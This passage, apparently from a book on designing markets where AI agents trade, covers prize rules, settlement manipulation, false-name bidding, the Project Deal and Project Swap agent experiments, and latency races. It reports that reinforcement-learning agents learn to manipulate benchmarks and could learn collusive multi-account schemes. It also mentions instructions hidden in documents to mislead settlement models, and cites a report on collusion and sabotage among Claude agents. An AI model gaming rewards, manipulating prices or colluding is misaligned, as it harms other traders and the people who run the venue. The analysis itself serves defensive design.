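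In a smaller test, two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker reader Claude Haiku 4.5, read invented news about 180 contracts in six worlds and forecast the outcomes. The news contained 481 independent items and 992 repeats, and the repeats barely affected either model's accuracy. But how the sponsor paid the monitor still affected who made money. When the sponsor paid for new evidence, people whose agent was Sonnet earned 12.5 (±2.6) units of simulated profit more per episode than people with Haiku. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9 (±3.9), so there may have been no real difference. The cause is unclear, and Chen and colleagues treat the six-world test as a pilot.

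Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of setting up the whole market on the same budget. In the first, each service pursued its own target: the monitor maximised reports, the market maker minimised its losses, the reviewer prepared for the worst case and the exchange maximised volume. In the second, one designer chose all the settings to maximise *J*, which rose from 2.62 to 4.69. Nearly all of the gain came from a different matching rule, so the result is only weak evidence for paying every service according to *J*. They had also predicted that tuning the monitoring and the reviewing together would help more as evidence became more useful for settlement, but it helped less.

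### One prize for the highest balance

Contests can have the same problem. Suppose fifty agents trade play money, and the organiser gives a single $10,000 prize to the agent with the highest final balance. A safe strategy always ends at $1,050. A gamble ends at $9,000 one time in ten and at zero otherwise, so its average is $900. If all fifty agents play safe, they split the prize and get $200 each. An agent that gambles while the others play safe wins the whole prize one time in ten, so its expected prize is $1,000.

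The other agents can make the same calculation, or learn the answer by trial and error. If all fifty gamble independently, each has an expected prize of $200 again. An agent that went back to safe play would then win only if the other 49 all failed, which happens about 0.6% of the time, so its expected prize would be $57. Gambling is the better choice however many of the others gamble, so all the agents end up doing it. They manage their money worse than before, none has a larger expected prize, and the organiser pays $10,000 to an agent that got lucky.

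Organisers have several remedies, but some of the popular ones make the problem worse. The table gives the expected prize for one agent that departs from safe play while the other 49 stick to it.

| Prize rule | Every agent, if all play safe | One agent that gambles |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of $10,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Ten prizes of $1,000 | $200 | $100 |
| $10,000 shared in proportion to balances | $200 | $149 |
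| One prize, highest total over nine rounds | $200 | $5,695 |
| One prize, highest median over nine rounds | $200 | $9 |

Ten equal prizes discourage gambling. A lone gambler succeeds one time in ten and then wins only a tenth of the money, so it averages $100, compared with the $200 it could expect without gambling. Graded prizes, which pay more for higher places, work only if the top prize is below $2,000, because a one-in-ten chance of $2,000 is also worth $200. Sharing the pot in proportion to balances works too. A successful gambler would hold $9,000 of the $60,450 in play and collect $1,489, but a one-in-ten chance of that is worth only about $149.

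Running many rounds can help an agent that gambles, because it gets more attempts. Suppose every round starts from a fresh stake and the prize goes to the highest total over nine rounds. An agent can gamble until it wins once, then play safe. One win is worth $9,000, more than the $8,400 from eight rounds of safe play, so the agent finishes first if it wins in any of the first eight rounds, which has a 57% chance. Ranking agents by their median round prevents this strategy, because a gambler would have to win at least five of the nine rounds to benefit.

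A risk-adjusted score subtracts a penalty for variability, such as half the standard deviation of an agent's results. The gamble has a standard deviation of $2,700, so it would score −$450, compared with $1,050 for safe play. The organiser cannot calculate this score from a single round, because a balance of $9,000 could come from either skill or luck.

The median and the risk-adjusted score can also miss the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose a strategy ends at $1,060 in 99 rounds out of 100 and loses everything in the other. Its average is $1,049.40, slightly below safe play. Yet 91% of the time it gets through nine rounds without a loss, and then it has a higher total, a higher median and no more variability than the safe agents. It would usually win a single prize under any of these scores, and if there were ten smaller prizes instead, it would usually win one of those. Selling insurance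 against rare disasters produces results like these, and a learning agent can end up with them without knowing anything about insurance.

Only the shared pot makes both the gamble and this strategy unattractive, because it comes close to paying for the average balance. It resembles the fixed share of output in Gabriel Carroll's model of an employer and a worker. But it rewards skill only weakly. An agent skilled enough to end at $1,100 while the rest end at $1,050 would receive $209 instead of $200, and an organiser who wants to attract the best programmers may get no entrants. A reasonable compromise is to pay most of the money in proportion to balances and spread a modest prize over many places for publicity.

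### Make-whole payments in American power markets

The electricity markets of California and the Midwest had an expensive gap of the same kind. In 2013 an energy subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle an investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees these markets. The subsidiary admitted the facts set out in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules.

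California's grid operator holds an auction the day before delivery to decide which power plants will run. If the market price is too low to cover what a selected plant asked for, the operator pays the difference, which is called a make-whole payment. Without it, plant owners who feared a loss would add a margin to their bids. But the rule measured the shortfall against the plant's asking price, and a plant could ask up to twice its estimated costs for the minimum amount it has to produce when it runs.

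JPMorgan controlled some old gas plants whose costs were usually above the market price, so the operator seldom selected them. From September 2010 the firm bid differently. At one plant, it asked about $90 each for the first 91 megawatt-hours, twice the estimated cost, when the market price averaged $30 to $35. It bid minus $30 for anything above that, offering to pay the operator to take the power. If the plant could produce another 130 megawatt-hours, the average price was about $19, which counted as cheap in the auction software. On the day of delivery, the firm priced the extra output slightly above the market, and the operator often told the plant to stay at its minimum. The operator then owed JPMorgan the full $90 per megawatt-hour for the minimum output. A factor in the payment formula also fell to zero in this situation, so the plant kept its market revenue for the same power as well.

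On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A payment of $34,605 would have covered the owner's loss, but the market operator paid $159,987. The following month, the firm's staff projected in a spreadsheet that the strategy would earn $1.5 to $2.0 billion in profits by 2018 if it worked for all the firm's California plants.

The firm continued to exploit the market rules after the gap was closed. FERC's investigators counted 12 bidding strategies, ten of which the firm began during the investigation. One worked because the auction software considered only one day at a time. The firm offered power at −$30 for the last hours of one day, waited for the software to select the plant, and then asked $999 for the hours after midnight. A power plant cannot stop at once, so the software had to buy its output while it slowed down, at $999 when the market price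 was about $12. Grid operators asked for four emergency rule changes in 2011 and 2012 because of the firm's bids.

None of this required AI, but the firm's method resembled a learning agent's. The grid operators sent it daily reports showing which bids they had accepted and at what price, and investigators concluded that the firm could usually predict the software's response after testing its strategies. The markets that did best already had some protection in place. In the Midwest, an employee of the grid operator manually blocked a payment of about $2.5 million for a run that used $123,000 of gas. The software there also did not allow make-whole payments while a plant was raising or lowering its output, and the firm lost $139,000 in a day on a strategy that relied on them.

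### The profit from moving a settlement price

When a contract pays according to a market price, a trader can change the payment by trading in that market. The temptation is easy to calculate in a simple model. A trader holds a contract on *Q* units, which gains *Q* dollars for every dollar that the settlement price rises. Each unit bought in the underlying market pushes the price up by *L* dollars, so buying *x* units raises it by *Lx* and the contract gains *QLx*. The purchases cost something too. The first unit costs almost nothing extra and the last costs *Lx* extra, so the average overpayment is *Lx*/2 and the total is *Lx*²/2. The profit is therefore

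$$\Pi(x) = L\left(Qx - \frac{x^2}{2}\right)$$

The slope of the trader's profit is *L*(*Q* − *x*), which reaches zero at *x* = *Q*, so the trader does best by buying as many units as the contract covers, for a profit of *LQ*²/2. With *Q* = 10,000 and *L* = $0.0001, the trader buys 10,000 units and raises the price by $1. The contract gains $10,000, the overpayment is $5,000 and the trader keeps $5,000.

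This assumes that the trader can later sell the units at the original price. If selling them pushes the price down just as buying pushed it up, the cost doubles, the most profitable purchase is 5,000 units and the profit falls to $2,500. Actual price impact is also rarely linear. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, show that when the lasting part of the impact is non-linear, manipulation can be profitable in a market with a single asset, even without a side contract.

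The formula is still a good guide to what a venue should worry about. Profit grows with the square of the position, so halving the position limit cuts the maximum profit to a quarter. Profit also grows with *L*, which is large in thin markets. Manipulation is therefore most profitable where a large market in contracts settles on the price in a small market for the underlying asset.

Averaging the settlement price is the usual defence. Let the venue divide the last part of the day into ten windows and settle on the average of the ten prices. If the impact of a purchase fades before the next window opens, buying *x* units in one window raises the settlement price by only *Lx*/10. The profit from each window is

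$$L\left(\frac{Qx}{10} - \frac{x^2}{2}\right)$$

which is greatest at *x* = *Q*/10, or 1,000 units. The trader makes $50 per window and $500 in all, a tenth of the earlier profit. With *n* windows the profit is *LQ*²/(2*n*). Everything depends on the fading, however. If the impact lasts until the final window closes, the trader can buy 10,000 units at the start, lift all ten prices by $1 and collect the same $5,000 as before.

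Averaging also makes it less likely that a venue has no price to settle on. The venue must still choose how to weight the trades. Suppose that 200 crates change hands on the apple exchange in the final hour at £20, in 20 trades of ten crates. A program with a contract on 1,000 crates then buys 20 single crates at £30, overpaying by £200 in total. If every trade counts equally, the average is £25 and the contract gains £5,000. If each trade is weighted by its volume, the average is £20.91 and the contract gains £909, which still leaves the program £709 ahead after the overpayment. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) proves more generally that, when an administrator cannot detect or deter traders who split their orders, the volume-weighted average is the best estimate of the market value among all unbiased weighted averages.

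A learning agent can discover this trade without instruction. In an experiment by Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, an agent whose portfolio was linked to a benchmark learned to manipulate it. A benchmark is a published reference price, calculated here from trades. The four use this result to question laws that depend on a trader's intent. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) gives the technical results. The simulated market has one potential manipulator, whose outside holdings gain or lose value with the benchmark, and many background traders. The background traders have no stake in the benchmark, follow very simple rules and do not reason about anyone else. Shearer and Rauterberg tested a simple manipulative strategy and strategies the manipulator found by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network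 to choose actions.

The manipulator did worse in the market, as expected from the *x*²/2 term in the formula, but more than made up for it on its outside holdings. Counting those holdings, the traders in the market were better off in total with manipulation than without it. The losses fell on people outside the market who had invested on the opposite side of the benchmark. A venue that judges its rules by the welfare of its own traders could therefore conclude that manipulation is beneficial. In the experiment, an ordinary profit reward was enough to teach an agent to manipulate, at least against traders who never adapt. It is harder to say how quickly an agent would learn to do so against traders who do adapt.

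### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, made the largest recent accusation of this kind, against Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money and relies heavily on algorithms. SEBI's interim order, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), describes trading in the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and in options on it. On one of the days it covers, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares. In the formula, this means *Q* can be very large while the market that sets the index is small enough to push. According to Fortune (2025), the firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, and SEBI said it would seize $570 million of that as unlawful gains. The dollar figures below use the same exchange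 rate, about 85 rupees to the dollar.

SEBI alleges two patterns of trading by Jane Street. In one, on 17 January 2024, the firm bought about $515 million of bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index, while building options positions equivalent to about $3.8 billion of shares that would profit from a fall. It sold the shares and futures in the afternoon, and the index fell. The firm made about $87 million on the options and lost about $7 million on the shares and futures.

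The other pattern is closer to the derivation. The options settle on the volume-weighted average price of the bank shares over the last half-hour of trading. SEBI says that on 10 July 2024 the firm sold about $330 million of shares and futures in the last hour, while it held options equivalent to a $5.2 billion bet on a fall. The sales came to about a sixteenth of the position, and in the linear model a trader with that ratio gains about 32 rupees on the contract for every rupee lost in the market. The settlement price had both standard protections, volume weighting and a half-hour average, but SEBI believes that a trader with a large enough position could still profit.

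Jane Street denies manipulation. In August 2024 it told SEBI that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta", delta being the exposure of an options position to movements in the index. A firm that stands to gain from a fall in the index can reduce that exposure by buying shares. SEBI replies that the options position in January was more than seven times the size of the share purchases, so the purchases could have offset only a small part of it. Selling shares near the close can also have a legitimate purpose, because a firm that holds shares against expiring options no longer needs them once the settlement price is fixed.

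SEBI's choice of days is also a reason for some caution. It started from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options and took nearly all of its 18 cases from that list. Any trader's best days tend to be days when the index moved in their favor. SEBI says it relies on the pattern of trading, not the profits. The size and timing of the trades are striking, but they don't show conclusively what the firm was trying to do.

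The case was still open in December 2026. SEBI's order let the trading ban lapse once Jane Street had put the alleged gains into escrow (SEBI, *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order*, 2025). Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that examinations by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It also asked for order logs and details of who had traded against it (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI answered that the firm had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). The tribunal has since directed SEBI to hand over additional documents, which Business Today describes as a partial victory for Jane Street (*Jane Street gets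 partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional*, 2026). The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the trading was manipulative.

SEBI has also found what it considers a similar scheme on a smaller scale. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes two related Indian entities that allegedly used futures trades to distort prices and profit on options. They chose smaller, less liquid shares, where *L* is higher and moving the price takes less money.

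### Contracts that settle on somebody's word

An event contract has no price to average. It settles on a source, such as an official statistic or a website, and a trader who can influence the source has no need to trade in any underlying market. The cost of doing so may be a bribe, a hacked password or a favour from a friend, and it does not rise with the size of the bet. If tampering costs *c*, a trader who buys *Q* contracts at price *p*, each paying $1, makes

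$$Q(1 - p) - c$$

There is no *x*² to make greed expensive. The venue can only keep *Q* small or *c* large.

A contract on the prediction market Polymarket shows how small *c* may be. Traders bet on whether Russian forces would capture an intersection in Myrnohrad, Ukraine, by mid-November 2025, and the contract relied on the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Shortly before the contract was due to settle, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The contract settled as "yes", and then the advance disappeared from the map, as 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* puts the trading volume at more than $1.3 million and the highest reported return at 33,000%, which is a profit of $99,000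 on a $300 bet.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit unauthorised and apologises for it, but does not mention betting or name anyone. According to Responsible Statecraft, a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit. The timing is suspicious, but no motive has been proven, and the people who profited may not have known about the edit.

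Either way, the contract was weak because it treated one moment of the institute's map as the truth, although analysts revise the map throughout the day. After the incident, the institute began to post a note on the map while work is in progress and another once the day's changes are final. A contract that paid out only on a final map, a day or two later, would have ignored an edit that lasted one night. Requiring a second independent source would have raised *c* further, but the contract would then have needed a rule for when the sources disagree.

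Chen and colleagues recommend much the same for contracts in general. Before trading starts, the terms should state what counts as the event and which sources are admissible. A proposed outcome should become final only after a period in which anyone can challenge it. They would separate trading from judging outcomes, and would not list some contracts that give traders a reason to bring about the event themselves. They also expect language models to gather the evidence for settlements. Someone with money on the outcome can publish a misleading document, or hide instructions to the model inside one, so a venue has to test its models against forged and conflicting sources before using them in settlements.

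## Deciding who may enter and with how many accounts

Rules about prizes, limits and penalties usually assume that each account is one competitor. This was roughly true while every account needed a person to run it. When copies of an agent cost almost nothing, even a well-chosen prize rule can fail. In the contest where fifty agents share $10,000 in proportion to their final balances, each gets $200 by playing safe. An operator who opens another 50 accounts has 51 of the 100 and collects $5,100 without trading any better. Position limits have the same weakness, because an operator whose limit is halved can open a second account and hold as much as before.

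The contest is vulnerable to participants who open extra accounts because the organiser gives each new account play money. Where participants bring their own money, splitting £1,000 across ten accounts doesn't let them buy more apples. A designer can therefore list everything the rules give each account, such as free money, a turn to make an offer or a clean record after a ban, and work out what a participant with a thousand accounts could do with it.

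### False-name bids

Extra accounts can also help bidders who spend only their own money. The standard example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items. Bidders state what each combination of items is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner *i* then pays for the loss that their presence causes to everyone else:

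$$p_i = \max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

Here *v*ⱼ is the value that bidder *j* stated, *x*\* is the chosen allocation and *x* is any possible allocation. The first sum is the value the other bidders could have had if bidder *i* had not taken part, and the second is the value they get under the chosen allocation. With a single item, the payment is the second-highest bid. As under the second-price rule, a bidder with one account can never do better than by bidding honestly.

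Suppose the auctioneer is selling two storage rooms. Two bidders each need both rooms, which are worth £10 to bidder 1 and £8 to bidder 2. If they bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays £8, the value bidder 2 loses by not getting the rooms. But bidder 2 can open two accounts that each bid £9 for one room. Together these bids total £18, which beats £10, so bidder 2 wins both rooms.

Without the first account, the best allocation would give both rooms to bidder 1, for a value of £10. With it, the others get £9, all of it credited to the second account. The first account pays the difference, £1, and the second account pays £1 for the same reason. Bidder 2, who values the rooms at £8, has bought them for £2, a gain of £6. The seller receives £2 instead of £8, and the rooms go to the bidder who values them less.

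Bidder 2 takes a risk if the other bids are secret, a situation that Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz study in *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019). If a third bidder has offered £7 for either room, each false account displaces a real buyer and pays £7, so bidder 2 pays £14 for rooms worth £8. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2006) proves that false names never help when the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that an extra item is worth no more to them when they already have others. If bidder 1 valued each room at £5 separately, the two false accounts would pay £5 each and bidder 2 would lose £2. A VCG sale of identical crates is therefore safe from false names if every buyer wants each further crate less than the last. Radio spectrum auctions lack this protection, since a licence may be worth more to a phone company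 that also holds licences for neighbouring regions.

Changing the payment rule cannot fully solve the problem. In 2004 Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that no auction of this kind can be both efficient, meaning that the items always go to the people who value them most, and false-name-proof, meaning that nobody ever gains by using extra accounts or bidding dishonestly.

The storage rooms example shows why, for auctions that never charge winners more than they bid and never pay losers. Suppose two separate people each value one room at £9, and bidder 1 values the pair at £10. An efficient auction gives the two people the rooms. Either of them could have bid £1.01 and still won, because £1.01 plus the other's £9 is more than £10, and would then have paid at most £1.01. So the auction cannot charge either of them more than about £1 when they bid £9, or they would do better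 to understate their value. But the auctioneer cannot tell two people from one person with two accounts, so bidder 2 can pose as both of them and buy the pair for about £2, even though an efficient auction would have given an honest bidder 2 nothing.

The designer can make a second account useless by selling the rooms only as a pair, under the ordinary second-price rule. But if the real buyers are two people who would each pay £9 for one room, they lose to bidder 1, and the sale creates £10 of value instead of £18. Otherwise, the designer has to check who owns the accounts.

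### The Southampton entries

A 2004 contest showed what one operator can do with many entries. It used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had made the game famous with two tournaments around 1980. Tit for Tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

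Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues organised the 2004 contest to mark the anniversary of Axelrod's work. It attracted 223 entries, 60 of them from a team at the University of Southampton. The Southampton programs opened with a set sequence of five to ten moves so that they could recognise one another. When two of them met, one sacrificed its own score by continuing to cooperate while the other defected and took 5 points a round. Against opponents that did not play the sequence, the sacrificial programs defected for the rest of the match to keep the opponent's score down. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other entries finished near the bottom. Kendall acknowledged that the rules did not forbid this.

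A simplified version of the contest shows how different rules would have worked. It has one favoured Southampton program, 59 helpers and 163 outsiders. Helpers and outsiders defect against each other, while the outsiders and the favoured program all cooperate with one another. The figures are average points per round, ignoring the opening moves.

| Rule | Favoured program | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
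| No limit on entries | 3.53 | 2.47 |
| No limit, but matches within a team do not count | 3.00 | 2.47 |
| As above, and each team counts as one opponent | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Two entries per team | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| One entry per team | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Ignoring matches within a team stops helpers from giving points to a teammate, but they can still hold down everyone else's score. Even a single helper is enough to win a close contest. To stop Southampton, the organisers would therefore have needed to limit each team to one entry and check that the teams were really separate. They did add a category with one entry per person in 2005. A one-entry limit prevents honest researchers from comparing several versions of a program, and it would also have kept Southampton's idea out of a contest meant to produce new ideas.

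The same scheme works in a trading contest. If every account starts with $1,000, ten accounts can make deliberately bad trades with an eleventh until it holds nearly $11,000. That is more than the $9,000 a successful gambler ends with, and it doesn't depend on luck. Agents may learn the scheme without a human designing it, since an operator who trains them on the highest final balance among them rewards this behaviour.

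### What each entry rule stops

| Entry rule | What it stops | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified operators | Anonymous duplicates, and banned operators who return under a new name | People without accepted papers or with good reasons to stay anonymous |
| Deposits | Walking away from trades, and breaches that the venue detects | People with little spare cash |
| Limits per operator | Multiplying prizes, turns and position limits | Teams that test variants, and firms that trade for several clients |
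| Agent registration | Agents that nobody can trace | Hobbyists, if the forms are long |
| Entry tests | Broken or careless agents | Small developers, and odd but harmless agents |

Limits per operator deal with false names directly, but they depend on verification. Without it, an operator limited to one account can open more under other names. Verification can fail if people lend their names to a friend or set up shell companies, so the venue has to check who receives the profits as well as who signed the form.

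A complete ban on extra accounts is often unnecessary. An investment manager may need separate accounts for separate clients, and a venue can allow this while adding the accounts together when applying position limits or awarding prizes. This means some paperwork for honest firms, but it removes most of the advantage of extra accounts. Adding accounts together for these purposes would not have fixed the storage auction unless the auctioneer had also treated the two £9 bids as one bid of £18, in which case Bidder 2 would have paid £10 for rooms worth £8.

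A refundable deposit does little to discourage anyone from opening a second account unless the venue can detect a breach and keep the money. Depositing £1,000 for a week costs the operator only about £1 in lost interest at 5% a year. A non-refundable fee is a stronger deterrent, but honest people have to pay it too. In the storage auction, a fee of slightly more than £3 per account would make bidder 2's trick unprofitable, but it would also exceed the £2 that bidder 1 gains when both bid honestly.

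A deposit works better against bidders who abandon unwanted purchases. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) examines bidders who use several false names and drop some of them after seeing the result. Suppose a bidder values the first storage room at £1.50 and has no use for the second. Bidding £9 for each from separate accounts would win both for £2, a loss of 50p. If the second account can withdraw, the bidder pays only £1 and gains 50p. The second room then stands empty, and bidder 1, who would have paid for both, gets neither. Any deposit above 50p would outweigh the gain, and the auctioneer would not have to find out who owns the accounts.

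Registration makes an agent traceable only if somebody checks the entries. ASPERN, a company that collects data on agents, counts 620,765 registrations under ERC-8004, an open standard for listing agents on a blockchain. It also counts 386,441 distinct owners, who have about 1.6 registrations each on average. But these owners are probably blockchain addresses, which anyone can create for free, so the number of people may be far smaller. Only 32% of the registrations have a readable description of the agent. An open list like this can help agents find each other, but a venue cannot use it to enforce a limit of one account per person.

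Entry tests help screen out agents that misread prices or flood the venue with orders, though an agent that passes may still behave badly later. They don't stop one operator from opening several accounts under false names, because if an agent passes, so will every copy of it.

### Project Deal

Even a market with one agent per verified person may not give everyone an equal chance. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for used goods among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, each represented by a Claude agent. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their owners again. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total,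 from more than 500 listed items, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

The entry rules were easy to enforce because the organisers knew every participant. Each participant had a budget of $100, and the software gave the agents turns at random, so a fast agent could not crowd out the others. These rules would work less well in an open venue, where a participant who opened a second account would get another $100 and twice as many turns.

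Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

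The people with the weaker agent apparently did not notice the difference. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. However, deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This split is consistent with chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to notice the difference.

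If people can't tell how good their agents are, competition between agents will not protect them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on their quality and on how users weigh better decisions against less effort, but users can't weigh quality they can't see. A venue could set a minimum standard by testing agents at entry, but that would exclude people with cheap agents instead of helping them. It could also show every participant recent prices for similar goods, or offer everyone the same good agent, as Project Deal did in its all-Opus markets.

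### Project Swap

A good agent also needs to know what its owner wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), by Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, studied this problem in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. On average, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

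Chen and colleagues describe a market with 201 participants. Scored by their own rankings, participants averaged 0.55 out of an attainable 0.89. Imprecise knowledge of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall (about 0.29), so an entry test of trading skill would have missed most of the problem. A venue that wants agents to serve their owners would do better to require each agent to show its owner a few sample choices before it trades.

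Hitzig and colleagues also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Chen and colleagues cite the project when they say that the first live agent marketplaces combine tests of agents with rules for registration, rate limits and failed deals. These rules suit a book swap well. Registration ties each agent to one person with one book, and a rate limit stops an agent from making too many offers. If an agent promises the same book to two people, a rule for failed deals determines who gets it and what happens to the other trade.

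Markets where software agents trade are older than language models. In the 1990s, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory had about 200 people trade through agents for six hours in a market called Kasbah.

### Whether agents built on one model are independent

Giving everyone the same good agent removes one inequality, but it leaves the venue with hundreds of accounts that may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that agreement among copies of one agent should count as one source. For agents that share a model but have different owners and instructions, the answer depends on how alike their errors are. If *N* agents make forecasts with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

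$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. When ρ is 0, a hundred agents are worth a hundred. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth only 3.3, and adding a million more hardly changes the number. The correlation in a real market is an empirical matter, and it may be lower where agents hold private information from their owners.

Agents that run on the same model can still compete with each other. All the agents in Project Deal were versions of Claude, yet they haggled over prices for owners with opposing interests. A venue that sets position limits or awards prizes should therefore count operators rather than models. Treating the Project Deal agents as one participant would have made no sense, because 69 people owned the goods.

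An exchange that relies on participants to behave differently should count how many different models they use. If it appoints three firms to post offers in bad weather, and all three run the same model and withdraw after reading the same forecast, it has less protection than it expected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents, warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad results for the group.

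Venues could respond by having operators declare their agents' models when they register. The venue could then publish the totals and require variety only from the few firms whose offers the market depends on. This seems better than capping each model's share of trading, which would shut out people merely for choosing a popular product. A cap is also hard to enforce, because an operator can switch models within a day or use several at once.

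## Choosing how orders are matched

After deciding who may trade, a venue must decide whose order trades first. This choice can matter more than how the venue pays its participants. In the simulated prediction market of Chen and colleagues, changing the matching rule produced nearly all of the gain from redesigning the whole market.

### The race for an out-of-date offer

In a continuous order book, the venue handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and a dealer, meaning a trader who stands ready to buy and sell all day, offers 100 shares at $100.05. News then lifts the value to $100.55. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine rivals send orders to buy at the old price. All ten saw the news at the same moment and have equally fast connections, so each has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first. The dealer loses 50 cents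 a share unless the cancellation wins, so the expected loss in dollars is

$$\frac{9}{10} \times 100 \times (100.55 - 100.05) = 45$$

Each rival can expect to gain $5. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage, where latency is the time a message takes to arrive. The rivals make money even though they have no information that the dealer lacks.

If only one rival buys a faster connection, it wins every race and collects $50 instead of an average of $5. If only the dealer buys one, it always cancels in time. If all ten buy one, each again has a one-in-ten chance of winning, but all have paid for the connection. This is a prisoner's dilemma with no natural limit on spending.

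Investors pay for it in the end. An investor who buys 100 shares at $100.05 pays the dealer 5 cents a share more than they are worth, or $5. Nine such orders cover the expected loss of $45. The dealer needs a tenth to do as well as the rivals, who expect $5 from the same news without offering anybody anything. More generally, let *n* be the number of investors' orders between one such piece of news and the next, *J* the jump in value and *h* the dealer's margin per share. Dealing and sniping pay equally well when

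$$n h = J - h, \quad \text{so} \quad h = \frac{J}{n+1}$$

When *J* is 55 cents, the margin is 5 cents with ten orders and about 9 cents with five. Large investors have a further problem because dealers offer small quantities. A dealer who offers 1,000 shares instead of 100 loses ten times as much in a race but seldom meets an investor who wants that many.

### What the races cost

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured one such race by comparing the prices of a future on the S&P 500 share index, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same shares and trades in New York. Over an hour or a minute, the two prices move almost together. Over a millisecond in 2011, the median correlation between their movements was 0.007, because the future and the fund trade in separate order books and one price must move first. This delay gave the fastest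 trader about a thousand chances a day to buy one and sell the other, worth some $75 million a year.

Between 2005 and 2011, faster technology cut the median duration of an opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per unit stayed at about 0.08 index points. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

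A record of completed trades shows only who won a race to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losers from the London Stock Exchange's message logs, which also include cancellations that came too late and immediate orders that arrived when there was nothing left to trade against. They examined about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, and races accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races.

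The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of them lost money, judged by the share price a second later. Spread over all trading outside the races, the profits came to about 53p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, assuming competition makes dealers pass on the whole saving. Their worldwide figure of $5 billion a year for shares is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. It also ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

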